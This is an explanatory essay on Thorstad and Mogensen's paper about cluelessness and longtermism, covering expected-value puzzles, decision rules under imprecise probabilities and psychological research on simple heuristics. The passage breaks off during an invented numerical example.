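# Heuristics for Clueless Agents: Thorstad and Mogensen on Ignoring Long-Run Effects

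## What problem does the paper set, and why do its authors reject the usual answers?

In moral philosophy and decision theory, cluelessness is deep uncertainty about whether an action's long-run effects will be good or bad on balance, how large they will be, and how likely they are. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen (2020) ask how anyone can rationally make ordinary decisions under such uncertainty if long-run effects account for most of what is at stake.

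The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, issued the paper in June 2020 as Working Paper 2-2020. Mogensen already worked there. Thorstad had just finished a doctorate at Harvard and joined in July, having given talks in Oxford on "Heuristics and longtermism" the summer before. No journal seems to have published the paper. The institute's page for Thorstad and Mogensen lists none, and the paper is absent from Thorstad's 2024 curriculum vitae and, as of June 2026, from the list of Thorstad's publications on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Their joint 2022 article in the journal *Synthese*, "Tough enough?", is a different work about methods that policy analysts use under deep uncertainty.

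### The two problems

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers also call this ex ante value, because one judges it by what one can know before choosing. Longtermism is roughly the view that in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future, and much of its support comes from expected value calculations. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and humanity might have 100 trillion if it spread to other worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose figures Thorstad and Mogensen use, conservatively estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least a hundred million lives. That estimate is based on some 10¹⁶ future lives.

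Bostrom was writing about deliberate efforts to prevent extinction, but ordinary acts also have some chance of affecting the far future. Thorstad and Mogensen's stock example is whether to get up early or sleep in. An early riser may get more reading and writing done. There is a very slim chance that the extra work leads to a book as enduring as Plato's *Republic*, and some chance that it influences students who later hold political power. The choice also changes whom the person meets that day, with effects on others that continue indefinitely. Even a minute chance of changing the course of history, multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, can easily exceed the value of an hour's sleep.

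Thorstad and Mogensen call the general claim ex ante axiological longtermism, or EAAL: in most cases, the vast majority of an option's expected value comes from its effects on the long-term future. ("Axiological" means that the claim concerns how good options are, and leaves open what anyone ought to do.)

People are also clueless about the long-run effects of their acts. Nobody knows, for example, whether getting up early today will make the far future better or worse, or how likely each outcome is. Getting up early might raise or lower the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills at least half of everyone alive, but no one can say which, or at least not by how much. If most of an option's expected value comes from such effects, people seem to be clueless about expected value too, and anyone who holds that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences has no idea what to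 do. This is the Problem of Decision Paralysis: in typical choices, it is unclear whether and how a rational agent should act.

The Problem of Decision-Making Demandingness has a different source, which is the work needed to calculate long-run effects properly. An agent would have to consider an enormous number of contingencies, down to whether a productive morning speeds up technology and so brings forward humanity's expansion into space in the 24th century. This would take years. An agent can face either problem without the other. With unlimited time but no useful evidence, she would still not know what to do. If she had a sound model that took a decade to run, she could get an answer, but she could not spare the time.

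Thorstad and Mogensen's puzzle concerns everyday decisions, such as setting an alarm clock. They do not try to remove either difficulty from every decision. They expect important life decisions and large projects to be hard, and they think people can be reasonably certain that some acts, such as nuclear disarmament, improve the long run. They set up the puzzle for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone. But most other moral theories also give consequences some weight and do not discount them merely for being far off, so a version of the puzzle arises for those theories too.

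### Evidence and cancelling out

Thorstad and Mogensen argue that finding out more before acting, the natural reaction to ignorance, cannot be the rule for ordinary life. It would worsen the problem of demandingness, because people would have to do research before even routine acts such as getting out of bed. It would not end paralysis either, because gathering evidence is itself an action, and its long-run effects are as obscure as those of most other actions. They do not object to research where the stakes justify it.

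A more ambitious answer is to deny EAAL by arguing that unknown long-run effects cancel out. If they did, both problems would disappear, because short-run effects would determine which option has the higher expected value.

The argument over cancelling goes back to James Lenman, who in 2000 raised cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates Lenman's worry with the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Far smaller acts also have consequences on that scale. Almost anything a person does shifts the timing of other people's days. A delay of seconds changes which child a couple conceives, and everything that child goes on to do is then a consequence of the original act.

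In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves agrees with Lenman that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another. She also agrees that the effects do not cancel in reality, because a sum of many independent pluses and minuses tends to drift away from zero, by an amount that grows with the square root of their number. But she argues that such effects can cancel in expected value. Suppose that helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a chain of changes in who is conceived, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. For every such story there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her leads to the dictator. If we give the two equal credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

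This reasoning needs some principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no evidence to distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its unrestricted form it does lead to contradictions. If all one knows about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a lower probability when each colour counts as a separate possibility. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, since the statistics of medical trials rely on one.

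She calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect systematically better long-run effects from one act, reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is distributing bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population by an amount that is hard to estimate, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Those arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply to them.

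Thorstad and Mogensen class most everyday choices as complex cases. Many considerations bear on whether to rise early, for example. People have good reason to think it makes them productive and some reason to think their productivity matters later on. It would be a striking coincidence if the expected long-run effects balanced exactly in one choice after another. Greaves herself lists how much to spend on clothes and whether to give up caffeine among the complex cases. Lok Lam Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), goes further and argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases collapses. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kindness, and they may grow up more charitable, but Greaves finds the effects of charity hard to weigh. Greaves, though, takes the everyday examples to suggest that cluelessness may be less of a problem than it seems. Hardly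 anyone feels clueless about caffeine, and she regards paralysis at every inconclusive argument as close to an illness. She wonders whether the worries of charitable donors are any better founded.

The best reply to this rejection comes from one of the paper's own authors. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, an article forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, points out that cancelling need not be perfect to matter. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, an agent thinks a long-run benefit of any given size exactly as likely as a harm of that size, and suppose that forecasts of the far future are mostly noise. Then she should shrink every forecast towards zero. In a model that Thorstad takes from Gabaix and Laibson, she multiplies it by

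D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance).

If the noise has 99 times the variance of her prior expectations, D is 1/100, and a forecast gain of 1,000 lives becomes an expected gain of ten. Thorstad adds that large effects seldom last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. If the probability of an effect falls quickly enough as its size grows, enormous outcomes contribute little to the expected value. On a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the probability of an effect above fifty lives is less than one in a million.

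Thorstad and Mogensen left some room for this answer in their 2020 paper, since they mainly attack the claim that long-run effects drop out entirely and concede that there may be something to the weaker claim that these effects do not dominate. But approximate cancelling has to be extremely good when astronomical quantities are weighed against an hour in bed. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a leftover difference of 10⁻¹⁶ in the chance of survival is worth one life. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the probabilities of huge effects fall quickly, and the evidence for that is a historical record far shorter than the future in question. The model also starts from a single, symmetrical probability distribution, and Thorstad warns in a footnote against assuming complete symmetry under complex cluelessness. The puzzle about the alarm clock is mostly solved for somebody who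 accepts a distribution of the right shape, but it remains for anybody who thinks the evidence supports no single distribution.

### Exact probabilities and negligible ones

Orthodox Bayesian decision theory has no separate category for cluelessness. A rational agent gives every relevant possibility a precise probability and every outcome a numerical value, then picks the option with the highest expected value. The philosopher John Broome advises doing this even when the probabilities are very hard to determine. This approach is still demanding, because someone has to build the model.

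The method does give an answer to the problem of paralysis, but Thorstad and Mogensen object that the answer is arbitrary. If an agent puts the chance that getting up early averts some future catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁶, she should presumably get up. But if she also puts the chance that sleeping in averts a similar catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁴, she should stay in bed. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved is one for getting up and a hundred for sleeping in. People cannot tell such small probabilities apart, so her decision would depend on a difference she cannot detect.

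They also hold that exact probabilities misdescribe the situation. Following the economist Frank Knight, they distinguish risk, where the evidence supports definite probabilities, from uncertainty, where it does not. This part of the case rests on an intuition that not everyone shares. Greaves allows that a sceptic who just settles on some probabilities and carries on may be right. Halstead, a commenter under Pablo's (2019) forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, thinks that credences should always be sharp. He adds that similar arguments would make people clueless about their own interests, yet nobody concludes that it is fine to walk into the road without looking. Max Daniel replied in the same thread that one's own interests are much easier to judge, because a life is short, few of the indirect effects of an act come back to the agent, and she can change course. A person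 can quit a job that goes badly but can do nothing about the dictator he once saved from drowning. Daniel's answer seems right about self-interest, but it does not address the main disagreement, which is over Halstead's claim that credences should be sharp.

If tiny probabilities cause the trouble, an agent might treat them as zero. Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, and a coin game shows its appeal. Someone who expects to die in 1,000 days can play a game in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, up to 1,000 times. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, she gains 2ⁿ days, and if heads never comes, she gains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ days. The first heads comes on toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, and heads never comes with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so each of the 1,001 possible outcomes adds one day to the expected gain, for a total of 1,001 days. An agent who values days equally and maximises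 expected value should therefore give up 999 of her remaining days to play. Yet with probability 7/8, heads comes within three tosses and she lives at most nine more days. Ignoring the tiny chances of vast prizes avoids this recklessness.

Thorstad and Mogensen do not dispute that discounting small probabilities might be rational, but they ask where the threshold lies. It cannot be as high as one in a thousand, since no sensible person treats every one-in-a-thousand chance as impossible. Below that, presumably nobody knows where the threshold falls, or on which side of it the long-run effects of getting up early lie, so the agent is back to guessing among probabilities too small for her to distinguish. Discounting would also save her little effort if she had to estimate each chance before discarding it. Monton's justification fits the case badly too. He argues that because people live only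 once, they have good reason to avoid options that will very probably make their lives go badly, which describes the coin game but not sleeping in.

### Sets of probability functions

Many philosophers who find single probabilities too definite represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called her representor. A clueless agent's set will be wide. On some of its functions, getting up early is more likely than sleeping in to reduce the risk of extinction, and on others it is less likely. This may describe her state of mind better, but it doesn't save her time, because a model with many probability functions takes at least as much work to use as a model with one. Whether it leaves her paralysed depends on the rule she uses to get from the set to a choice.

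A small example brings out the differences. Let the representor contain three functions, A, B and C, and let the options have these (invented) expected values:

| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get up early | 100 | 40 | −100 |
| Sleep in | −99 | −40 | 100 |
| Snooze for half an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule that Thorstad and Mogensen call Liberal permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. Getting up early is permissible because it ranks highest on A and B, and sleeping in because it ranks highest on C. Snoozing is ruled out because it ranks highest on none. But Liberal can also permit worse options. With a wide enough representor, there will be some function on which spending the day poisoning pigeons in the park has better long-run prospects than going to work, and Liberal then permits that too. Thorstad and Mogensen call this defect callous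 liberalism.

The Conservative rule requires an option to rank first on *every* function. None of the three options does, so the agent acts irrationally whichever she chooses. Most ordinary decisions are not dilemmas of that kind.

Supervaluationists try to keep what is plausible in both rules. An option that ranks highest on all functions is determinately permissible, one that ranks highest on none is determinately impermissible, and any other option has no determinate status. Here snoozing is determinately impermissible, while getting up early and sleeping in have no determinate status. Thorstad and Mogensen call this quietism, since it gives no verdict on most of what people need to decide. Greaves, by contrast, finds a supervaluationist rule the most promising of those she considers, because its indeterminacy might explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. These judgements are compatible,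 since Greaves wants to describe the predicament and Thorstad and Mogensen want to resolve it.

The Hurwicz criterion does give definite answers. It scores each option by a weighted sum of its best and worst expected values, with weights the agent is free to choose. At equal weights, getting up early scores 0, sleeping in 0.5 and snoozing 0, so she should sleep in. A one-point difference between two worst cases decides the result, and function B, on which getting up early wins by 80, has no effect. If she instead puts 60 per cent of the weight on the worst case, snoozing wins. For a clueless agent, the extremes will be futures of astronomical suffering and of flourishing across the galaxy, and Thorstad and Mogensen find it implausible that only these should count.

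They say that every proposed rule has one of these four faults, but they do not discuss maximality, a prominent rule on which Mogensen had based *Maximal cluelessness* the year before (published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021). Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some single alternative beats it on every function. All three options in the example are therefore permissible. Even snoozing passes, because getting up early beats it only on A and B, and sleeping in beats it only on C. Greaves discusses the same rule under the name "liberal criterion", which is easily confused with the Liberal rule above. The two rules agree when there are only two options. When there are more, maximality permits everything that Liberal permits and sometimes more.

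So only the charge of callous liberalism applies to this rule, and it applies more strongly than it does to Liberal. The charges of dilemma and quietism don't apply, because with a finite list of options at least one is always permissible, and each is either definitely permissible or definitely not. Mogensen says the rule's main fault is that it can permit an option that is best on none of the probability functions. In its favour, the rule does not invent a preference where the functions disagree, and it allows people to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, as many do and as Liberal forbids. But it has another fault, which appears in sequences of choices. If an agent is offered one bet that pays $15 if some proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed, the rule lets the agent turn down both and so pass up a certain $5.

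Mogensen claimed only that nobody can rule maximality out, and he applied it to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for around $4,500. Mogensen argued that, given how little anyone knows about the long-run effects, a reasonable representor will include some function on which Make-A-Wish does more good, so under maximality an impartial donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. He was prepared to tolerate that permissiveness there, but in 2020 he and Thorstad count it against Liberal.

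Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that Mogensen never directly argues that maximality is better than trusting an unformalised sense of what is good or effective, which people seem to fall back on. Mogensen had concluded that no compelling decision theory supports the usual rankings of charities while taking both the long run and the depth of the uncertainty seriously. In their joint paper, he and Thorstad ask how people should go about making up their minds, and do not try to supply such a theory.

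## How can it be rational to decide without weighing the long run?

Thorstad and Mogensen build their own answer on three decisions in which, they think, it is fairly clear how a sensible person would proceed.

Suppose someone has a billion dollars to give to any cause. She should gather a lot of evidence and compare many options. Some will be longtermist projects, such as efforts to prevent human extinction, and she should model their long-run consequences in detail. Others will be what Thorstad and Mogensen call benchmark interventions, which address short- or medium-term problems such as global health and poverty. She should model these in detail too, but it is unclear whether she would gain much by modelling their effects beyond several hundred years.

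If she has five hundred dollars, she should hand the decision to a larger organisation with more capacity to research it. If she can't, she should do a hurried version of what the billionaire does, with less evidence and much sparser models. If she is deciding whether to get out of bed, she should gather no evidence and choose quickly, with a few short-term consequences in mind.

So long-run effects matter less to the deliberation as the stakes fall and as the options are less aimed at the long run. Thorstad and Mogensen present these verdicts as intuitions and ask readers to suppose they are correct. Their advice on benchmark interventions is open to doubt. Bed nets are Greaves's main example of complex cluelessness, and if EAAL is true, a model that stops after a few centuries probably leaves out most of their expected value. The billionaire would then be comparing part of the expected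 value of bed nets with a much larger share of the expected value of, say, preventing pandemics.

### What to do and how to decide

To reconcile the verdicts with EAAL, Thorstad and Mogensen use a distinction that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon drew in 1976. Substantive rationality concerns what to do, such as whether to get up or which charity to support, while procedural rationality concerns how to decide. At both levels, we can ask which option or procedure is best, which one a person ought to choose, when she deserves blame, and what a virtuous person would choose.

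EAAL by itself implies nothing about how to deliberate. A person can accept that most of the expected value of getting up early lies in the far future and still hold that she ought to decide by thinking about her first meeting. Thorstad and Mogensen conclude that clueless people often can't work out which option they ought to choose, but can often see fairly easily how they ought to decide. They think both of their problems are about decision procedures. The worry about demandingness is that people apparently ought to use very laborious procedures, and the worry about paralysis is that there is often no clear procedure to use.

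How much this settles depends on whether a good decision procedure makes the resulting acts rational. Simon wrote that "behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On an indirect reading, acts inherit their rationality from the deliberation behind them, so someone who gets up after a sensible quick decision has acted rationally, and the question is settled. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Thorstad argues against this reading and assesses procedures directly, separately from the acts they produce. The 2020 paper also fits the direct reading, on which a rule for deciding whether to get up can be rational even if nobody knows whether getting up is. Thorstad and Mogensen accept this, and claim only that it is much clearer how people ought to make up their minds than how they ought to act.

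### Frank and the armed robber

The distinction would not help if procedural rationality reduced to substantive rationality, because ignorance about acts would then carry over to procedures. Thorstad and Mogensen consider two such reductions and reject both.

According to one proposal, an instance of decision-making is rational if and only if it yields a rational decision. Thorstad and Mogensen object with the example of Frank, whose evidence makes shares in Acme Corp the investment with the highest expected utility. Frank buys the shares, but only because mysterious voices in his head guide him, so he makes the rational choice in an irrational way.

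Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives an example in the opposite direction. A traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets every condition, a method called satisficing. This is sensible because searching takes effort, but it can lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one for nearly $150.

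The other proposal is that an instance of decision-making is rational if and only if it would be rational to decide to deliberate in that way. Thorstad and Mogensen answer it with a case from Derek Parfit. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. If the man could make himself temporarily mad, he should, because threats would then have no effect on him. The robber could also count on him not to record the getaway car's number, and so would have no reason to kill the family to avoid being caught. Deciding to go mad would be rational, even though the man's reasoning while mad would not be.

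### Procedures that tend to work

Both reductions concern single occasions, but a more general view holds that a procedure is rational if procedures of its kind tend to produce good decisions, allowing for the effort they take. Neither example counts against this view. Listening to voices is a bad way to pick shares, whatever the voices recommended on the day Frank bought Acme, and madness usually leads to terrible decisions, even if it would help during this robbery. Thorstad and Mogensen conjecture that every other reduction also fails, but they give no example against this one.

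They also seem to need something close to it, because when they later defend simple rules, they appeal to "decision quality" and argue that a simple rule can best balance the quality of decisions against the time and effort of making them. Whether or not this is a reduction, anyone who recommends a procedure because it leads to good decisions has to know something about which decisions are good.

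An agent can have reason to trust a heuristic without knowing whether it will get a particular decision right. A forecaster's record, for example, can show that she does better than chance before anyone knows whether tomorrow's forecast is right. But establishing that record requires comparing her past forecasts with the weather, and nobody has compared past decisions with their effects on the far future.

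Repeating the decision doesn't help either. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that deciding by short-run effects gains a person one more unit of short-run value per morning than tossing a coin. Suppose also that the probability functions in her representor put the average long-run difference between the two procedures anywhere from −50 to +50. The overall advantage of the short-run rule then lies between −49 and +51. Over thousands of mornings, chance variation averages out, but she still doesn't know what the average is. As with acts, the Liberal rule permits both procedures and the Conservative rule permits neither. She could decide on the basis of the one unit she is sure of, but she would need a reason for setting aside the part she cannot assess.

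The problem of demandingness is easier to answer at this level. No one could build a complete model of the long-run effects of getting up, so nobody is required to build one, whatever it might reveal. Thorstad makes a similar point in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* with Fermat's Last Theorem. Before the theorem was proved, most people could believe it, but no reasonable theory of inquiry would have required them to find a proof. We can therefore rule out some procedures as beyond our abilities without knowing anything about the far future. A procedure that is possible but takes ten years is harder to dismiss, since someone has to weigh the lost decade against an answer of unknown value. Limits of ability also give us no way to choose among easy procedures, which include tossing a coin and always sleeping in.

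### DiGiovanni's objection

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni raised a closely related difficulty in a June 2026 forum post, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, and named Thorstad and Mogensen's paper as a target. He argues there that people are clueless about what is best from an impartial point of view. The post's "normative premise" concerns c-preference, his term for preferring one action to another because of an impartial, altruistic comparison of their possible consequences. In his view, to justify a c-preference, one needs reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value.

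*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the post, points out that the premise allows people to reach the idealised verdict indirectly, without adding up the consequences themselves. A heuristic could in principle be one way to do this. DiGiovanni replies to Thorstad and Mogensen that the fact that a heuristic favours an action doesn't by itself explain why the action is better. One also needs grounds for believing that the heuristic tracks the action's expected consequences, as the idealised self would judge them.

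Thorstad and Mogensen defend heuristics as ways of deciding and do not infer that the chosen act is impartially better. DiGiovanni's summary of their position, that people can compare actions by using heuristics, is therefore slightly inaccurate. But the objection applies equally well to the choice between heuristics. Someone who favours one rule over another on impartial grounds, because of the consequences of following it, needs a reason to expect those consequences to be better overall.

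In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue that past success supports a heuristic only if there is reason to think that whatever made it work before is also at work in the new case. A rough understanding of psychology explains why gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a bad one to the stock market. They add that no longtermist has ever observed a decision turn out well for everyone and for all time. For example, someone who gets up early for years can learn how much she writes before noon, but she can't learn from this how her writing will affect the 24th century.

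In his 2026 post, DiGiovanni also argues against judging procedures by their average results, in response to defenders of precise probabilities. Averaging over many decision problems requires deciding how much weight to give each kind. Those weights amount to a precise probability distribution, and the dispute is over whether the evidence supports one. The same argument counts against the view that a rational procedure is one that tends to produce good decisions.

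Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the competition. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the 76 entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. That doesn't show Mogensen accepts the normative premise. DiGiovanni's post lists him among the critics who think some actions are obviously better than others from an impartial standpoint, and that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive which action has the better total consequences, so intuitions about it are only as good as people's grasp of those consequences. The same doubt applies to the intuitions behind the three cases, insofar as they rest on a sense of what works out best.

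### Thorstad's later theory

Thorstad has since developed a fuller theory of bounded rationality, the study of what rationality requires of agents with limited time, information and mental capacity. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* assesses acts separately from the deliberation that leads to them, an approach it calls "level separation". Booking a hotel room is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility. Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, is rational if no other way of deliberating has higher expected utility. The effort of thinking affects only the assessment of the deliberation. Because the two assessments are separate, a rational way of deliberating can lead to an irrational booking without any paradox.

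This is close to the proposal that Parfit's case was meant to refute, since going mad has the highest expected utility while the robber is in the house. Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) suggests a way to avoid this problem. In an online symposium on the book in Syndicate, Thorstad explains that a rational inquiry must be the best one available and must respond properly to the reasons provided by the inquirer's evidence. Frank's reliance on the voices fails the second condition, and presumably the madman's reasoning does too.

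But the added condition does not remove the cluelessness, because the expected utility of a way of deliberating includes the consequences of the acts it leads to. If EAAL is true, most of what matters about those consequences is in the far future. The theory explains how a rational procedure can produce a wrong act, but a clueless person can't use it to identify which procedure is rational.

Thorstad's exchange with Z Quanbeck in the symposium suggests a possible reply. Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding, because people's inquiries rarely maximise expected value. Someone reading celebrity gossip could instead be finding out how to do the most good. Thorstad answers that good options are often easy to identify even when the best one is not. A defender of heuristics could likewise say that a quick decision in the morning only has to be shown to be a good procedure, not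 the best one. This is convincing when the difficulty is the number of options. A shopper looking at a shelf of artisanal vinegars, to use an example from *Two paradoxes*, can pick any affordable bottle with the right flavour. The reply is much less convincing when nobody knows whether the total effect is positive or negative, because then nobody can tell whether the procedure is good.

In later work, Thorstad also gives a reason to doubt that the far future matters so much to ordinary choices. He recalls in the symposium that when he arrived at the Global Priorities Institute in 2020, some longtermists argued that people should choose even their breakfast mainly by its expected effect on the long-term future. He thinks longtermists overestimate both the size of future risks and the importance of addressing them. If long-run effects seldom dominate, as he argues in *The scope of longtermism*,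 then short-run reasoning tracks expected value and meets DiGiovanni's demand. But then EAAL is false, and the puzzle disappears without any appeal to procedures.

A more promising reply is to keep EAAL but deny that impartial value is the only standard of rationality. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, including a prudential kind concerned with a person's own well-being. Thorstad objects that it need not be easier to work out what a smaller set of reasons supports. But under cluelessness it usually is easier, because a person's own interests exclude almost all of the far future. A quick rule for getting up can be rational for someone because it serves her health and work, and she can check whether it does. DiGiovanni's argument is compatible with this, since he says it undermines only impartial altruism and other very far-reaching value systems.

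The reply does little to help the donors, though. Someone who wants her five hundred dollars or her billion to do the most good for everyone, whenever they live, has no narrower standard to use. Thorstad and Mogensen also pose their puzzle for impartial consequentialists, so even the person deciding whether to get up would have to give up impartial consequentialism to use this reply.

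## Do simple rules choose better when the ignored effects are the largest?

Thorstad and Mogensen look to psychology to explain why a rule that ignores most of what matters might be a good way to decide. Psychologists have spent decades comparing simple rules with elaborate ones. In this research, a heuristic is a simple rule that uses only part of the available information. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can use the recognition heuristic and predict that the one she has heard of will win.

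Thorstad and Mogensen rely on two defences of such rules. One is the trade-off between accuracy and effort. Using more information usually improves a decision, but it takes time and energy, and eventually the improvement is not worth the effort. The other is that a simple rule sometimes does better than a complex one even when effort is not a concern, which psychologists call a less-is-more effect. Much of the research on these effects comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's group in Berlin. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, stress the difference between the two defences. People who use heuristics only to save effort should give them up when they have time to spare, but where less is more, working harder would not improve their decisions.

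A less-is-more effect would be better for a clueless person, because she could then ignore the far future without making worse decisions. If she ignores it only to save effort, she gives up some quality in her decisions and has to hope that the loss is small.

### How extra information can make predictions worse

Thorstad and Mogensen explain less-is-more effects with the problem of predicting how many miles a car will run in its lifetime. A statistical model should include the car's make, model and design. Adding the weight of the driver looks harmless, but it tends to make predictions about new cars worse. The reason lies in a standard result:

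Expected predictive error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

The left-hand side is the average squared error for a new car drawn at random from the same population. Irreducible error comes from noise that no model can remove. Bias is a model's tendency to predict too high or too low. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to a different sample of cars. Every extra variable raises the variance because it lets the model match more coincidences in the sample, such as a few heavy drivers who happened to buy bad cars. Once the model includes make and design, the driver's weight adds so little information that it reduces the bias by less than it raises the variance.

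Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves came closer to the sampled temperatures, but a fairly smooth curve, a degree-four polynomial, best predicted temperatures outside the sample, because more flexible curves also fitted the noise.

They also report a 1999 study in which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared multiple regression with two simple rules on 20 data sets. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using clues such as writing scores. Multiple regression estimates a weight for each clue from the data. Tallying just counts the clues on each side. Take-the-best goes through the clues, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two schools. Regression fitted the known data best,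 but both simple rules were more accurate on new data, even though take-the-best used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) recall a similar surprise from 1979, when Makridakis and Hibon tested 22 forecasting models on 111 business and economic time series and found that a very simple model, which relied mostly on the latest observations, predicted better than complex ones.

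None of these researchers thinks simple rules always do better. Early work found that tallying predicted better than regression when the outcome was hard to predict, when there were ten or fewer cases for each clue, and when the clues overlapped. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments, and in one of them take-the-best did worse than a more laborious version of the same rule.

The far future seems to meet the first two conditions better than anything else. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, call it a key discovery that, other things equal, simple heuristics are more likely to match or beat complex strategies when uncertainty is greater. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, extend the case for simple rules to situations in which nobody can foresee all the possible outcomes. But they also want researchers to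 test such rules against competing strategies on new data, and somebody has to know the right answers to score such a test. In a tournament that Hertwig and colleagues describe, the experimenters hid up to 80 per cent of a game's payoffs from the players. They could still score every strategy because they knew the payoffs themselves, which nobody does for the far future.

### Tennis players and betting odds

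To show that the recognition heuristic works, Thorstad and Mogensen cite two studies of the men's singles at Wimbledon. Serwe and Frings (2006), in *Who will win Wimbledon?*, asked amateur tennis players and laypeople which names they recognised among the players of 2003. They then ranked the players by how many people had heard of them and predicted that the better-known player would win each match. Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007), in *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, did the same two years later with 79 amateurs and 105 laypeople. Herzog and Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, reanalysed both sets of data and compared the share of correct predictions:

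| Basis of the prediction | 2003 (96 matches) | 2005 (127 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Names known to amateur players | 72% | 68% |
| Names known to laypeople | 64% | 67% |
| Two official rankings | 68% and 66% | 70% and 69% |
| Betting odds | 79% | 79% |

So people who knew little about tennis could, as a group, predict about as well as the official rankings. Individuals did less well, because the rule works only if a person knows exactly one of the two names. Depending on the group, the typical participant could use it for 11 to 41 per cent of the matches, and was right in 67 to 73 per cent of those. If she guessed the rest, she was right in 51 to 59 per cent of all matches.

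The betting odds predicted matches better than recognition did in both years. Odds draw on far more information, including news that arrives just before a match, so in these studies more information mostly led to better predictions. The results show that a rule that takes very little effort can be fairly accurate, which supports the trade-off between accuracy and effort much more than it supports less-is-more.

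Herzog and Hertwig also explain that recognition works in sport because successful players appear in the news more often, so more people have heard of them. When someone decides whether to get up early, there is no such link between what comes easily to mind and what happens in the distant future.

### The seven factors

Thorstad and Mogensen list seven factors that help to determine how much weight a sensible decision procedure gives to the long run. The first three concern the trade-off with effort and the other four concern bias and variance. For the alarm clock and the billion-dollar donation, they come out roughly like this:

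| Factor | Setting the alarm | Giving away a billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Decision costs | A serious model would take years | Years of research cost little beside the sum |
| Predictability of long-run effects | Close to none | Better for projects that aim at the long run |
| Stakes | An hour of sleep or work, as far as anyone can see | Very high |
| Number of variables | Everything that a changed day might affect | Still very many |
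| Auxiliary assumptions | How one person's output affects technology | How space travel and nearby planets affect future population |
| Estimation bias | Nearly every input is a guess | Inputs such as the speed of future spaceflight are guesses too |
| Testability | Nobody has observed the long-run effects | Nobody has observed them here either |

The last four factors hardly distinguish the two cases. If they were enough to justify ignoring the long run in the morning case, they would come close to justifying it for the billionaire. Thorstad and Mogensen think she can probably do better with detailed long-term models, so the difference has to come from the first three factors.

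If EAAL is true, though, even the decision to get up may have enormous stakes. The trade-off must therefore depend on how much further thought would improve the choice, rather than on the stakes alone. That improvement depends on the size of the long-run effects and on how well anyone can predict them.

### Predicting well and choosing well

In an invented example, option A is better than option B by 1 unit in the short run. In the long run, A is equally likely to be 100 units better or 100 units worse. The agent's estimate of the long-run difference is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 units.

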